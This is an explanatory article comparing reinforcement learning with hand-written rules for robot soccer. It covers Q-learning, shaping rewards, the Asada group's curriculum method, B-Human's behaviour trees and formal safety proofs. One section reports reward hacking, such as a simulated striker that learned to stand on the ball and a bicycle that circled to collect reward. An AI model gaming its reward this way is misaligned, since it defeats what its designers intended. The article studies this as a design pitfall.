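# Teaching Robots by Success Signals or by Hand-Written Rules

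## What a designer specifies in each approach

Engineers can get a robot to do a task in two broad ways. They can write rules that fix what the robot does in each situation, or they can let it try the task many times, score its attempts numerically, and run an algorithm that changes its behaviour to raise the score. This learning by trial and error is usually called reinforcement learning. Robot soccer is convenient for comparing the two approaches because the task is easy to state and researchers have tackled it both ways since the 1990s. In a simple version, a small wheeled robot with a camera is alone on a patch of floor with a ball and a goal, and it has to put the ball in the goal.

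Both approaches produce a policy, a mapping from what the robot observes to what it does. For this robot, the observation might be the camera image, or just the positions of the ball and the goal in that image, and the output might be a command to each wheel. A policy can also involve chance. For example, when the ball is to the left, the robot might turn left with 90% probability and otherwise drive straight. A rule-based controller is a policy whose decisions and movements people specify in code, formulas or parameters. A learned policy does the same job, but an algorithm adjusts it to determine what the robot does, without a programmer deciding each case.

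### Episodes, rewards and returns

An episode is one attempt at the task. It begins from a starting position and ends when the ball crosses the goal line, when the attempt fails (for example, the ball rolls off the floor), or when time runs out. Somebody then puts the robot and the ball back for the next episode.

Each episode is divided into time steps. At each step the robot observes, acts and receives a reward, which is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook that sets out this scheme, treats the reward calculation as outside the learner, even when it runs on a computer inside the robot's body. The reward defines the task, so the learner must not be able to change it at will.

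The learner's aim is a large total over the whole episode, and a large reward on the next step may be a poor way to get it. The total of the rewards still to come is the return. Most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, each R is a reward, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Suppose the robot turns towards the ball, drives up to it and pushes it over the line, receiving a reward of 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, the return at the start is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. After the turn it is 0.9, and just before the final push it is 1. If the robot had needed ten steps, the return at the start would have been 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

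Without discounting (γ = 1), both routes would have earned exactly 1. The textbook chapter has an exercise on this problem, in which a robot in a maze gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and shows no improvement. The designer wanted the robot to escape quickly, but a quick escape earns no more than a slow one. Either a discount or a reward of −1 for every step would make quicker escapes earn more.

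How heavily the designer discounts future reward affects the robot's style of play. In simulations reported in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asada, Noda and colleagues, 1996), a ball-shooting robot took many steps to make sure of the shot when the discount factor γ was 0.999, but shot at once when it was 0.6. For some purposes it is right not to discount at all. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) uses an undiscounted reward of 1 on completion and nothing afterward, so a policy's average return equals the probability that it succeeds within the time limit.

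The average matters because the ball does not roll the same way twice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, writes the objective as

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where θ stands for the adjustable settings of the policy and E for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Reinforcement learning is a search for settings that make J large.

### How trial and error changes the policy

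The difficulty in that search is working out which actions led to a reward. The turn towards the ball brought no reward when the robot made it, but the robot could not have scored without it. Many algorithms deal with this by learning a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from a situation. A ball in front of an open goal has a higher value than one in the far corner, even though nobody has scored yet. Values also depend on the policy, since the same situation has a lower value for a robot that usually misses. The simplest way to estimate them is to average the returns that followed each situation over many episodes.

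Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in a doctoral thesis in 1989, estimates something slightly more useful: Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. With such numbers in a table, the policy is simple. The robot looks up its situation and takes the action with the highest entry. After every action the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

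Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" is the largest entry among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose the robot is near the ball and drives forward, a choice whose table entry is 0.40. It gets no reward, but it arrives in a situation whose best entry is 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. With α = 0.25, the entry for driving forward rises to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.48, even though no goal has been scored.

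The same arithmetic produces much slower progress at the start of training, when every entry is 0. The first goal raises only the entry for the final push, to 0.25. If the robot repeats the route and scores again, the entry for the approach to the ball rises to about 0.06, and the entry for the opening turn does not change until the third goal. The effect of scoring spreads back one step at a time, and a robot that never scores by accident has no success to learn from. The robot must also keep trying actions that its table ranks low, or it will never discover that some are better. Where there are too many situations for a table, as with raw camera images, a neural network can supply the estimates instead.

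### Rules, helper rewards, success signals and demonstrations

Designers build their knowledge into these robots in four ways, which are easy to confuse because all four can concern the same advice, such as "get to the ball".

In a hand-written rule, the designer specifies the action the robot must take, such as turning left if the ball is left of centre in the image. The robot follows the rule whether or not turning left leads to a goal, and a mistake in the rule stays until somebody edits it.

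A helper reward, which researchers usually call a shaping reward, gives the robot points for following the advice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a real robot learns to move a ball to a goal. It earns reward for getting closer to the ball, bringing the ball closer to the goal and facing the ball, plus a bonus of 10 when the ball crosses the line. These rewards don't prescribe specific movements, so the robot may approach the ball by any path, or give up some approach reward if another path earns more overall.

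Helper rewards can fail because the robot learns to maximise the reward, even when that does not serve the designer's purpose. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a striker in a simulation of RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, that received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out. It learned to go to the ball and stand on it, and averaged 1.7 goals. Another learner in the same scenario, which had to reach a set level of reward and so kept searching, averaged 74. Researchers call it reward hacking when a robot earns high reward in a way the designer did not want.

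Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives an artificial example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal worth 100. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment with the same fault, in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal but not punished for driving away, went round in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

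The theorem behind the lecture comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traces well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the helper reward. In the safe form, the designer gives each situation s a score Φ(s), such as one that rises as the ball nears the goal, and sets the helper reward for moving from s to s′ to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With no discount (γ = 1) and a score that rises by 3 per step, going forward earns 3 and going back loses 3, so a round trip earns no net helper reward and still incurs any penalties for moving. A policy that is best with this helper reward is also best without it, but a badly chosen score may not speed up learning.

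A success signal leaves out the advice about getting to the ball and records only whether the task was achieved, with 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto's chapter recommends this approach, using chess as an example. A program should be rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces and lose. The designer still has to define "achieved" as something measurable. For robot hands, *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) counts a cup as grasped when it is at least 0.20 m high and a light bulb as screwed in after more than one full turn. The measurement can be wrong. The ball-moving robot of 2026 detects goals from its own estimate of the ball's position, which sometimes registers a goal that did not happen, so the researchers count real goals separately. Whatever makes the judgement, such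 as a sensor, a classifier or a larger model, is called a success detector.

A demonstration is a recorded example of the task being done, usually by a person steering the robot. The advice about the ball is implicit in what the person did. *Physical AI* contrasts imitation learning, which fits the demonstrated actions, with reinforcement learning, which optimises outcomes. A policy that copies a cautious driver will be cautious, even where a faster approach would score as often. Designers can combine the two methods, as they do for many current robot arms. The policies for these arms are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. They learn first from demonstrations and then from rewards.

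| | What the designer supplies | For the ball and the goal | What is left to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | The action for a given situation | If the ball is left of centre, turn left | Carrying out the action |
| Helper reward | A measure of progress, and its weight against other rewards | A small reward whenever the ball gets closer to the goal | Which actions bring progress, and how to get from progress to a goal |
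| Success signal | A test of whether the task is done | 1 if the ball crosses the line, otherwise 0 | The whole course of action from start to goal |
| Demonstration | Recordings of the task being done | A person steers the robot through fifty goals | What to do in situations missing from the recordings |

### Success alone is a matter of degree

A learning problem needs more than a robot and a goal counter. Tsao and colleagues formally define it in six parts: the situations the learner can distinguish, the actions open to it, how the world responds, the spread of starting positions, the time limit and the 0-or-1 reward. Physics or a simulator determines how the world responds, and people choose the rest. The textbook chapter calls the choice of how to represent situations and actions more art than science.

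Each choice builds in knowledge about the task. If the camera covers only a narrow angle and the policy has no memory, the robot cannot learn which way to turn for a ball that has left the picture. The ball-moving robot of 2026 chooses its forward, sideways and turning speeds thirty times a second, so it doesn't have to work out what each motor should do. It would have to learn far more if the designer had it set motor voltages instead. In *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025), the robot starts between 0.5 and 2 metres from the ball, close enough to come across it often. With a time limit of ten seconds, a slow, safe dribble counts as a failure. Asada and colleagues rewarded only goals, but they still picked their robot's situations, actions and starting positions by hand.

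Rewards can also combine success signals with hand-written terms, in varying proportions. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* uses the success test as the main reward and adds small penalties for fast or jerky motion that are the same in every task. The task of placing a plate in a dish rack also has an extra reward for returning the arm to its resting position. The humanoid striker relies much more on its designers' ideas about kicking. It gets a reward of 1 for every step with the ball in view and another reward for the ball's speed towards the goal, which the designers capped at 6 so that the robot couldn't exploit it by kicking the ball excessively fast. Such terms take work to tune. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes the common practice of adding up several reward functions, each with its own weight, and notes that no systematic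 procedure exists for tuning the functions or the weights.

Some recent methods try to provide step-by-step guidance with less of this work. Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish moves in past successful episodes from moves in failed ones, and use its output as a helper reward. The guidance therefore comes from the success signal, but the classifier needs some successes to learn from. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) instead starts from a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. The formula gives graded feedback before any attempt has succeeded, but a person has to write it and specify much more about the task than whether the goal was reached.

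A fair comparison between rules and learning has to count everything people put in. A rule-based controller takes the time of someone who understands the robot and the game, while a learned policy takes a great many attempts, real or simulated, as well as the time people spend on rewards, starting positions and resets. Performance is the easiest thing to measure, in goals per hundred attempts and in seconds per goal, though one policy may score more often and another faster. It is harder to judge whether a person can tell from the policy what the robot will do and why. Thousands of Q-values are much harder to read than a line of code about turning left, a problem known as opacity, but a few hundred interacting rules can also surprise their author. The comparison should also cover robustness, meaning how well a policy keeps working when conditions or opponents differ from those it was built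 or trained for. A robot that scores nine times in ten on its home floor may do much worse on carpet, with a heavier ball or against a goalkeeper, whether its policy was hand-written or learned.

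## One robot task done both ways

In work published in 1996, Asada and colleagues at Osaka University trained a wheeled robot to shoot a ball into a goal, rewarding it only for scoring, and then tried hand-written controllers on the same task. The best hand-written controller scored more often than the learned policy but took more steps to do it. The group also worked out why learning only from a reward for scoring was so slow and how a designer could speed it up.

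### What the robot could see and do

The robot was a radio-controlled vehicle about 30 cm wide and half a metre long, carrying a Sony camcorder. The camera was its only source of information and covered an angle of just 36 degrees. The learning algorithm had no information about the size of the ball, the location of the goal or the focal length of the camera. Training took place in a simulator, on a field three metres square with a goal 90 cm wide.

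Q-learning with a table needs a finite list of states, the situations that the robot can tell apart. The designers built this list by hand from coarse categories. The ball could be at the left, centre or right of the image and look small, medium or large, giving 9 combinations. The goal had the same categories of position and size, and could also face left, front or right, giving 27. With both in view there were 9 × 27 = 243 states. In *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Asada, Noda and colleagues (1995) also count 18 states with only the ball in view, 54 with only the goal and 4 with neither, for a total of 319.

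Four states cover "neither in view" because the robot remembered on which side the ball and the goal had each disappeared. This memory fixed a problem in early simulations, where the robot had a single "ball lost" state and moved at random whenever the ball went out of view.

Each of the two motors could run forward, stop or run backward, so there were 9 possible motor commands, and the table had 319 × 9 = 2,871 entries. Each command lasted a thirtieth of a second. When the robot was far from the goal, driving forward for that long hardly changed how large the goal looked, so the robot usually stayed in the same state. The designers therefore defined an action as one motor command repeated until the state changed.

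The robot received a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.8. Asada and colleagues considered rewarding it for getting closer to the goal. They expected this to shorten training considerably, but saw no easy way to keep the robot from settling on behaviour that was better than similar alternatives but still poor.

### Why a week of training was not enough

At first they placed the robot and the ball at arbitrary positions. In almost every episode the robot crossed the field line without scoring, and after a week of computing on a Silicon Graphics workstation the learning had not converged. A year earlier, Asada and colleagues had reported that learning the task converged in about a day on the same kind of machine, but they did not describe the starting positions.

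Their explanation follows an analysis by Whitehead (1991). Suppose that the goal is k steps away, that the robot has m actions to choose from in every state, and that only one of them leads a step closer. All Q-values start at 0, so the table gives no guidance and the robot chooses at random. In the worst case, by their rough count, it needs m trials to find the right action in one state, and m × m × … × m = mᵏ trials to get all k of them right and score for the first time. That goal changes only the Q-value of the final step. Learning the step before it takes another mᵏ⁻¹ trials, because one action fewer is now left to chance, and so on back to the start. The total is

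mᵏ + mᵏ⁻¹ + … + m

With nine actions and five steps, this is 59,049 + 6,561 + 729 + 81 + 9 = 66,429.

Now suppose the robot starts one step from the goal. It finds the scoring action within 9 trials. The designer then moves it back to two steps away, where it needs at most 9 more trials to find an action that leads to a state it already knows how to handle. Five such stages take at most m × k = 9 × 5 = 45 trials. A sixth step would raise this total to 54 and the other total to 597,870.

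The calculation assumes that an action always has the same result, that reward comes only at the goal, and that a Q-value counts as learned once it rises above 0. It also assumes the designer knows the exact order of the states on the way to the goal. Asada and colleagues concede that a designer who knew this order would not need the robot to learn. The numbers illustrate how fast the work grows under each method and are not estimates of training time.

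The exponential growth in search time also depends on wrong actions setting the robot back. If a wrong action left the robot where it was, the robot would need nine trials per state on average, or about 45 to score its first goal from five steps away. Whitehead proved that search time grows exponentially with the depth of the task when random actions lead away from the goal more often than towards it, but only linearly when both are equally likely. In Whitehead's calculations, a 55% chance of moving away from the goal was enough to make the search impractically long. The soccer robot probably faced worse odds, since only three of its nine motor commands moved it forward and leaving the field ended the episode.

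The designer can also fix the problem without changing the starting position. Koenig and Simmons, in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that search time no longer grows exponentially if the designer penalises every action or fills the table with suitable starting values. Either change can make actions the robot has already tried look worse than untried ones, so that it searches systematically instead of at random. The failed week is therefore evidence against random search from a table of zeros, but much weaker evidence against success signals in general.

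### Learning from Easy Missions

Asada and colleagues chose to change the starting positions, and called their method Learning from Easy Missions. It needs only a rough idea of which situations are easy. For the soccer robot they used the apparent size of the goal, which grows as the robot gets nearer. The method has five steps:

1. Pick a feature of the state that changes in a known order on the way to success, here the goal's apparent size.
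2. Group the states by that feature, ignoring everything else. The first group holds all states in which the goal looks large, the second those in which it looks medium, and the third those in which it looks small.
3. Run many episodes from varied positions in the first group, with random actions, and update the Q-values after each action.
4. Take the highest Q-value in each state of the group and track how much these values change over a set interval. When the total change has become small, move the starting positions to the next group.
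5. Stop when the last group has settled.

"Small" in the fourth step means less than α(1 − γ)/γ times the sum of those highest Q-values. In a preliminary test on a simulated grid, with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, this threshold was about 3% of the sum. Training time on the grid rose almost linearly with the distance to the goal, whereas it rose exponentially without the method.

Three coarse groups of states give much less information than the exact order that the calculation assumed, and they save less time. Asada and colleagues estimate that if training without the method takes time proportional to eⁿ, where n is the number of states, three groups reduce it to 3 × eⁿᐟ³, which is still exponential but with a third of the exponent.

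In the soccer simulator, the starting positions moved from "large" to "medium" after about 1.5 million time steps and to "small" after about 4.7 million. At 33 milliseconds per step, 4.7 million steps take about 43 hours of continuous play, which is a strong reason not to train on the real robot. The sum of Q-values rose far higher than it did when the robot started from arbitrary positions. It rose nearly as far when the robot always started in the "large" group, because a robot that starts near the goal still wanders into harder situations and learns from them. The sum shows how far value had spread through the table, which is only an indirect measure of how often the robot scored.

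Here the designer advises the robot only on where to start, not on how to act. Asada and colleagues argue that a partly wrong order therefore slows learning without harming the final policy, whereas a learner that copies demonstrations needs them to be correct. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey, lists the method among the earliest of its type. Researchers are still developing it, for example for tasks with rare rewards in *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

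That ordering is possible only because the designers had split each state into categories such as goal size, a requirement that *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) also notes. Reverse curriculum generation, a 2017 successor, needs one known goal state and finds suitable starting positions by moving randomly outward from it.

### The learned policy against hand-written controllers

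For comparison, Asada and colleagues first wrote servo controllers, which continually measure an error and correct in proportion to it. Their first controller steered by the angle between the ball and the goal, and set the speed by the distance to the ball:

turning rate = 0.3 × (x_goal − x_ball) / f

forward speed = 0.3 × l

Here x_goal and x_ball are the horizontal positions of the goal and the ball in the image, f is the camera's focal length and l is the distance to the ball. When the ball and the goal are in line, the turning rate is zero and the robot drives straight. They then added a second controller for when the ball appeared between the goalposts. It steered by the ball alone and accounted for how fast the angle and the distance were changing.

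| Policy | Success rate | Mean steps to score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 78.5% | 56.6 |
| One servo controller | 72.3% | 64.3 |
| Two servo controllers | 98.6% | 73.2 |

The servo controllers relied on calibrated measurements of this particular robot and camera. They used the focal length to convert a position in the image into an angle, and the radii of the wheels and the distance between them to convert a desired speed and turning rate into commands for the two motors. They also needed the distance to the ball, whereas the learner had only "small", "medium" or "large".

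Asada and colleagues attribute the 98.6% to this knowledge. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the single controller used the same kind of calibration and did worse than the learned policy. The gain of 26 percentage points came when a person noticed a situation that needed to be handled separately and wrote a formula for it.

The servo controllers took more steps because they kept turning the robot to line up the ball with the goal, which made it weave. Better-chosen constants might have straightened its path, but Asada and colleagues thought choosing them would take much more knowledge of the robot's dynamics and friction.

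Which policy is better depends on how much a miss matters. The learned policy missed about 21% of the time, and the pair of controllers missed between 1% and 2% of the time. But if a miss took as many steps as a goal, the learned policy would score about as often as the pair, once every 72 steps compared with once every 74. Asada and colleagues do not report how many attempts the percentages are based on, so the gap of 6 percentage points between the learned policy and the single controller may be partly due to chance.

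The other opponent was a set of rules by a student who had spent a long time watching the robot in the simulator. In plain words, they are:

- If the ball is out of view, turn towards the side where it disappeared.
- If the ball is in view but not yet close, drive forward.
- If the ball is close and the goal is in the centre, drive forward.
- If the ball is close and the goal is to the left, or was lost to the left, back up to the right. If the goal is on the other side, back up to the left.

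Asada and colleagues call these fuzzy rules, although each condition in their listing is simply true or false. They tested the rules at various robot and ball speeds. The rules succeeded about as often as the learned policy and needed about 10% fewer steps. The researchers suspect that the learner's random experience included useless episodes, such as hitting the ball while reversing, which distorted some Q-values and left detours in the learned path.

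The student's rules are the fairer comparison, because they use the same coarse categories as the learner and no calibration. The servo controllers used exact image positions, so their results reflect both how finely the robot could see and whether its behaviour was hand-written or learned. With equally coarse vision, hand-written and learned behaviour scored about equally often. However, the student had the advantage of having watched the simulated robot at length, and nobody recorded how many hours went into the rules, the servo formulas or the learner's state categories.

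Asada and colleagues found the result encouraging because the learner came close without human intervention. The robot did learn the shooting itself that way. In one run it turned until it found the ball, dribbled it towards the goal and shot, though nobody had divided the task into those parts. But people had chosen the 319 states, repaired the "ball lost" state and ordered the starting positions, so the experiment does not show how learning would compare without this preparation, or with the neural networks that later soccer robots use instead of a table.

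### How the discount factor set the style of play

The learned policy's 56.6 steps also depend on the discount factor, which the designer set to 0.8. The robot played safe at 0.999 and shot at once at 0.6, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose the robot can shoot now or spend five more actions lining up the shot, and ignore any second chance after a miss. Lining up multiplies the value of a goal by γ⁵, where γ is the discount factor, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of scoring by a factor of more than 1/γ⁵. At 0.999, a relative improvement of about half a percent is enough. At 0.8 the chance has to triple, and at 0.6 it has to rise almost thirteenfold.

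In the 1995 experiments, the robot with γ = 0.999 scored fewer goals in the same time than those with 0.8 or 0.6. But Asada and colleagues warn that if γ is too low, the reward fades so quickly with distance that the robot may lose track of the route to the goal. A different γ could therefore have shifted the learned policy's results in the table towards either caution or speed.

### From the simulator to the real robot

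The robot on the laboratory floor carried out the policy from the simulator and did no learning itself. The simulator's values for size, friction and camera angle only roughly matched reality. The camera sent its pictures by radio to computers beside the field, which picked out a red ball and a blue goal, looked up the state and sent back a motor command. In almost 100 trials the robot scored about 60% of the time, about 20 percentage points lower than in simulation.

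Asada and colleagues blame the robot's failures first on the ball, whose centre of mass was off-centre and which often rolled in unexpected directions. The second cause was image noise. The vision system got every part of the state right only about 60% of the time, and its most common error was judging the ball smaller than it was. Radio interference made the state completely wrong in about 15% of cases. The policy still worked despite many of these errors because they rarely lasted. When the ball and the goal were both in the centre, driving forward was also correct whatever size the ball appeared to be, but misjudging the distance of a ball off to one side could make the robot miss.

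They report no such trials for the servo controllers or the student's rules, so the 98.6% is not evidence of how the controllers would have done on the floor. An off-centre ball would have caused problems for both, and image noise might have affected a formula that relies on exact positions either more or less than it affected coarse categories.

The choice of states caused one failure that more training could not have fixed. A robot standing between the ball and the goal could not score, because its only memory of them was the side on which each had disappeared from view.

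The group later let the robot build its own states. KAKEN's *強化学習による移動ロボットのための状態空間の自動構成法に関する研究* (1996), a project report in Japan's database of research grants, describes a robot that began with two states, "goal reached" and everything else. It split them whenever its experience did not fit its current model. People still chose the features, such as the size and position of the ball. The real robot learned to shoot in about an hour and a half. When the researchers suddenly doubled the ball's size, the robot's success rate fell, then recovered within a few attempts. A robot following the student's rules would have kept treating the bigger ball as a closer one until somebody edited them.

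## Writing the rules for a robot player

The student who wrote rules for Asada and colleagues' robot needed only a few, because the robot had one ball, one goal and nobody in its way. A robot that plays matches also has to find the ball among other robots, coordinate with its teammates on which one goes for it, stay upright and follow the referee's calls. B-Human, a team from Bremen that has won thirteen world championships at RoboCup, publishes much of its code for playing matches. According to B-Human's *At a Glance*, the software has about 150,000 lines of C++. In 2026 the team played in the first match between two full sides of eleven humanoid robots (Smith, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*, 2026).

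Some of that software is learned rather than written as rules. Neural networks find the ball in the camera image, and in 2026 the team changed robots and switched to learned walking, kicking and getting up. Before that, the team scripted most movements by hand for the NAO, a small humanoid, and documented the work in unusual detail.

### From camera image to motor command

B-Human divides the work into layers, starting with perception. The camera the team uses on its current robot, the 95 cm tall Booster K1, takes 60 images a second. Hand-written code finds the field lines by scanning each image for regions of one colour, while neural networks find the ball and the other robots.

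Perception makes mistakes, such as missing the ball behind another player or detecting one where there is none. A second layer therefore combines detections over time to estimate where everything is and how fast it is moving. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement and then moves the estimate part of the way towards what the robot measures. If the filter predicts the ball at 2.0 m, the camera measures 2.3 m and the filter gives that measurement a weight of one third, the new estimate is 2.1 m. The robots also share their estimates over WiFi, since each sees only part of the field.

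The next layer assigns roles. Under a simple rule, the robot closest to the ball becomes the striker, but two robots with different estimates may each calculate that it is the closest. B-Human acknowledges that its role assignment sometimes fails to send exactly one player to the ball, because the robots' estimates can disagree and the competition rules restrict communication.

The strategy code then issues a command such as "shoot at the goal" or "pass to a teammate". A layer of skills below it works out details such as the type and angle of the kick, and can override the command if an opponent is in the way. The motion layer turns the result into motor commands, which the robot accepts 500 times a second.

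### State machines

Programmers need a way to organise the choice of behaviour, and the older of the two common ways is the finite state machine. It consists of a list of states, each with its own behaviour, and conditions for switching between them. The robot is always in exactly one state. TU Darmstadt's *Option play_straight_ahead*, part of a soccer program, has three, with distances and times that are presumably in millimetres and milliseconds:

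- **Go to ball.** Approach the ball. On seeing it closer than 250, switch to "at ball".
- **At ball.** Walk forward while turning towards the ball, or only turn if it is more than 45 degrees to the side. If it is farther than 300, switch to "go to ball". If it has been out of sight for more than 600, switch to "stand".
- **Stand.** Stand still and search with the head. On seeing the ball, switch to "at ball".

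With a single threshold at 250, a ball at about that distance would make the robot switch back and forth many times a second as the distance estimate wobbled. The gap between 250 and 300, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents this. The rules contain no condition about the goal, so the robot pushes the ball in whatever direction it is facing.

State machines become unwieldy as they grow. Three states allow 6 switches between states, but twenty allow 380, and a programmer who adds a state has to consider switches to and from all the others. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives this growth as one reason behaviour trees have displaced hand-written state machines across robotics. B-Human still uses state machines for some individual skills.

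### A striker as a behaviour tree

A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the program works through from the top many times a second. Each pass is called a tick. The nodes at the ends of the branches check a condition or perform an action, and report success, failure or "running", which means that the action needs more time. These nodes are connected by two other kinds, sequences and selectors. A sequence runs its children in order and stops as soon as one fails or is still running. A selector also runs its children in order, but stops as soon as one succeeds or is still running, so their order sets their priority.

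*Behavior Decision System (dbehavior)*, the documentation of a robot soccer program, contains a small striker tree. Here it is with the program's own settings filled in, read as metres and radians, except for the kick distance of 0.25 m:

- Selector
  - Sequence "shoot"
    - Is the ball closer than 0.25 m?
    - Are the ball and the goal in the same direction, to within 0.3 radians (17 degrees)?
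    - Kick.
  - Sequence "chase"
    - Is the ball visible?
    - Walk to the point 0.20 m short of the ball, on a straight line from here.
  - Search: turn on the spot.

Suppose the ball is 1 m ahead with the goal directly behind it. On the first tick the ball is too far away, so "shoot" fails and the selector moves on to "chase". The robot walks at 0.3 m per second and comes within range after 2.5 seconds, or 75 ticks at the program's rate of 30 a second. On the next tick both conditions for shooting hold, and the robot kicks. If an opponent takes the ball away first, the robot goes back to chasing it, even though nobody wrote a rule for that switch.

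If the robot starts between the ball and the goal, it walks to the ball and ends up with the goal behind it. The ball is close enough, but the directions to the ball and the goal differ by 180 degrees, so "shoot" fails. "Chase" then succeeds at once, because the robot is already 0.20 m short of the ball. Every later tick has the same result, so the robot stands there until somebody else moves the ball. A programmer can fix the tree with a third sequence that takes the robot around the ball, but must then add hysteresis at the 17-degree threshold, or the robot may switch back and forth between circling and shooting.

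The original kick distance is 0.15 m. If the first condition uses that value, the robot stops 5 cm out of range and never shoots, even in the easy situation. Each number looks reasonable by itself, and someone would notice the fault only by reading the settings file alongside the walking code.

### Scripting the movements

The simplest way to script a movement is to store a series of joint positions, called keyframes, and have the robot move smoothly from one to the next. According to B-Human's *Motion Control*, the NAO robot used keyframes to get up and to make goalkeeper saves. One keyframe sets the six joints of the left leg to −3.9°, −0.2°, −84.6°, 123.7°, −52.9° and 2.3°. The programmers also added conditions, such as one that aborts the movement if the torso leans too far. *Humanoid TeenSize Open Platform NimbRo-OP* (2018) describes another robot, whose makers built a motion editor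 for designing kicks and get-up movements. B-Human had no such tool and wrote the angles into a configuration file.

Stored positions suit movements that start from a known pose and go the same way each time. Walking has to respond to pushes and uneven steps, so programmers usually write formulas that compute each step from the requested speed and the sensor readings. B-Human's *Walking* describes a walk in which the body swings from side to side, taking the weight off one foot so that the robot can lift it. The next step begins only when pressure sensors in the soles detect that the weight has shifted to the other foot. To keep its balance, the robot multiplies the speed at which its torso is tipping forward by a constant and adds the result to the ankle angle, so that the foot pushes back harder when the robot tips faster. B-Human adapted this walk from one by another RoboCup team, whose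 *rUNSWift Walk2014 Report* (2014) covers the underlying physics of an inverted pendulum.

Model-predictive control goes a step further and leaves the movement to an optimiser. People write a model of the robot, a cost to minimise and limits to respect. Many times a second, the controller uses the model to predict what different series of commands would do over the next second or so. It picks the series with the lowest cost, carries out only the first command, and then repeats the calculation from fresh measurements. A common model for walking treats the robot as a single mass at a fixed height h:

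a = (g/h) × (x − p)

Here a is the forward acceleration of the mass, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), x is the position of the mass and p is the point under the foot through which the floor pushes back. If the mass is 0.25 m high and 2 cm ahead of that point, it accelerates forward at about 0.8 m/s², and the robot starts to tip. The cost might be

J = Σ [(v − v*)² + w(p − p*)²]

summed over the predicted steps, where v is the speed, v* the speed requested, p* the middle of the sole and w a weight. The essential limit is that p must stay within the sole, since the floor cannot push where there is no foot.

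This is still a rule-based controller, because people specify the model, the cost function and the limits, though not the joint angles. The cost function resembles a reward, and people have to tune its weights in much the same way. However, the controller needs no training, because it solves a new optimisation problem at every step. Its model has to be accurate enough to be useful and simple enough for the controller to solve the problem in time.

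### The case for rules

A rule works as soon as somebody writes it, with no training episodes and no helper rewards to balance. When the robot does something odd, a programmer can find the condition that caused it. B-Human replays the data a robot recorded during a match and inspects what the code computed from it. In the striker tree, such a replay would directly identify the 17-degree condition.

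The programmer can then often repair the fault without changing the rest. B-Human's *Zweikampf* (German for "duel") describes a skill for duels that compares possible kicks in several directions and rejects any that would put the ball off the field or require too large a turn. When the robot was near the opponent's goal line, with the ball between it and the line and no opponent close by, this could rule out every kick, and the robot only moved into position between the ball and its own goal. The team added a rule that makes the robot switch after a short time to dribbling, which has no limit on turning.

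Rules are also a direct way to make a robot obey the laws of the game. B-Human's skill layer keeps players out of the area around the ball when the opponents have a free kick, whatever the strategy code has commanded. This is useful because RoboCup changes its laws every year, as *B-Human 2017* notes. In *Designing a Skilled Soccer Team for RoboCup*, Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) describe how such a change affected learned skills in a simulated league. Their team's dribble was so hard to stop that the organisers made it a foul to keep the ball within 0.12 m for more than five seconds with no opponent closer than 0.75 m. The new law made two learned skills unusable, and the team had time to retrain only one of them, though it still won the championship. A programmer could have written the law as a condition with a timer, but the robot would still have needed a good way to release the ball and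 regain it.

### Proving that a rule is safe

For some rules, it is possible to prove what the robot will never do. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for a wheeled robot that may always brake but may accelerate only if its distance d to every obstacle satisfies

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. The formula covers the worst case. If the robot accelerates fully until its next decision, it travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b), and the two distances add up to the right-hand side. So at every decision the robot still has room to stop, and by induction it never hits a stationary obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues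 checked the argument with a theorem prover, including for curved paths.

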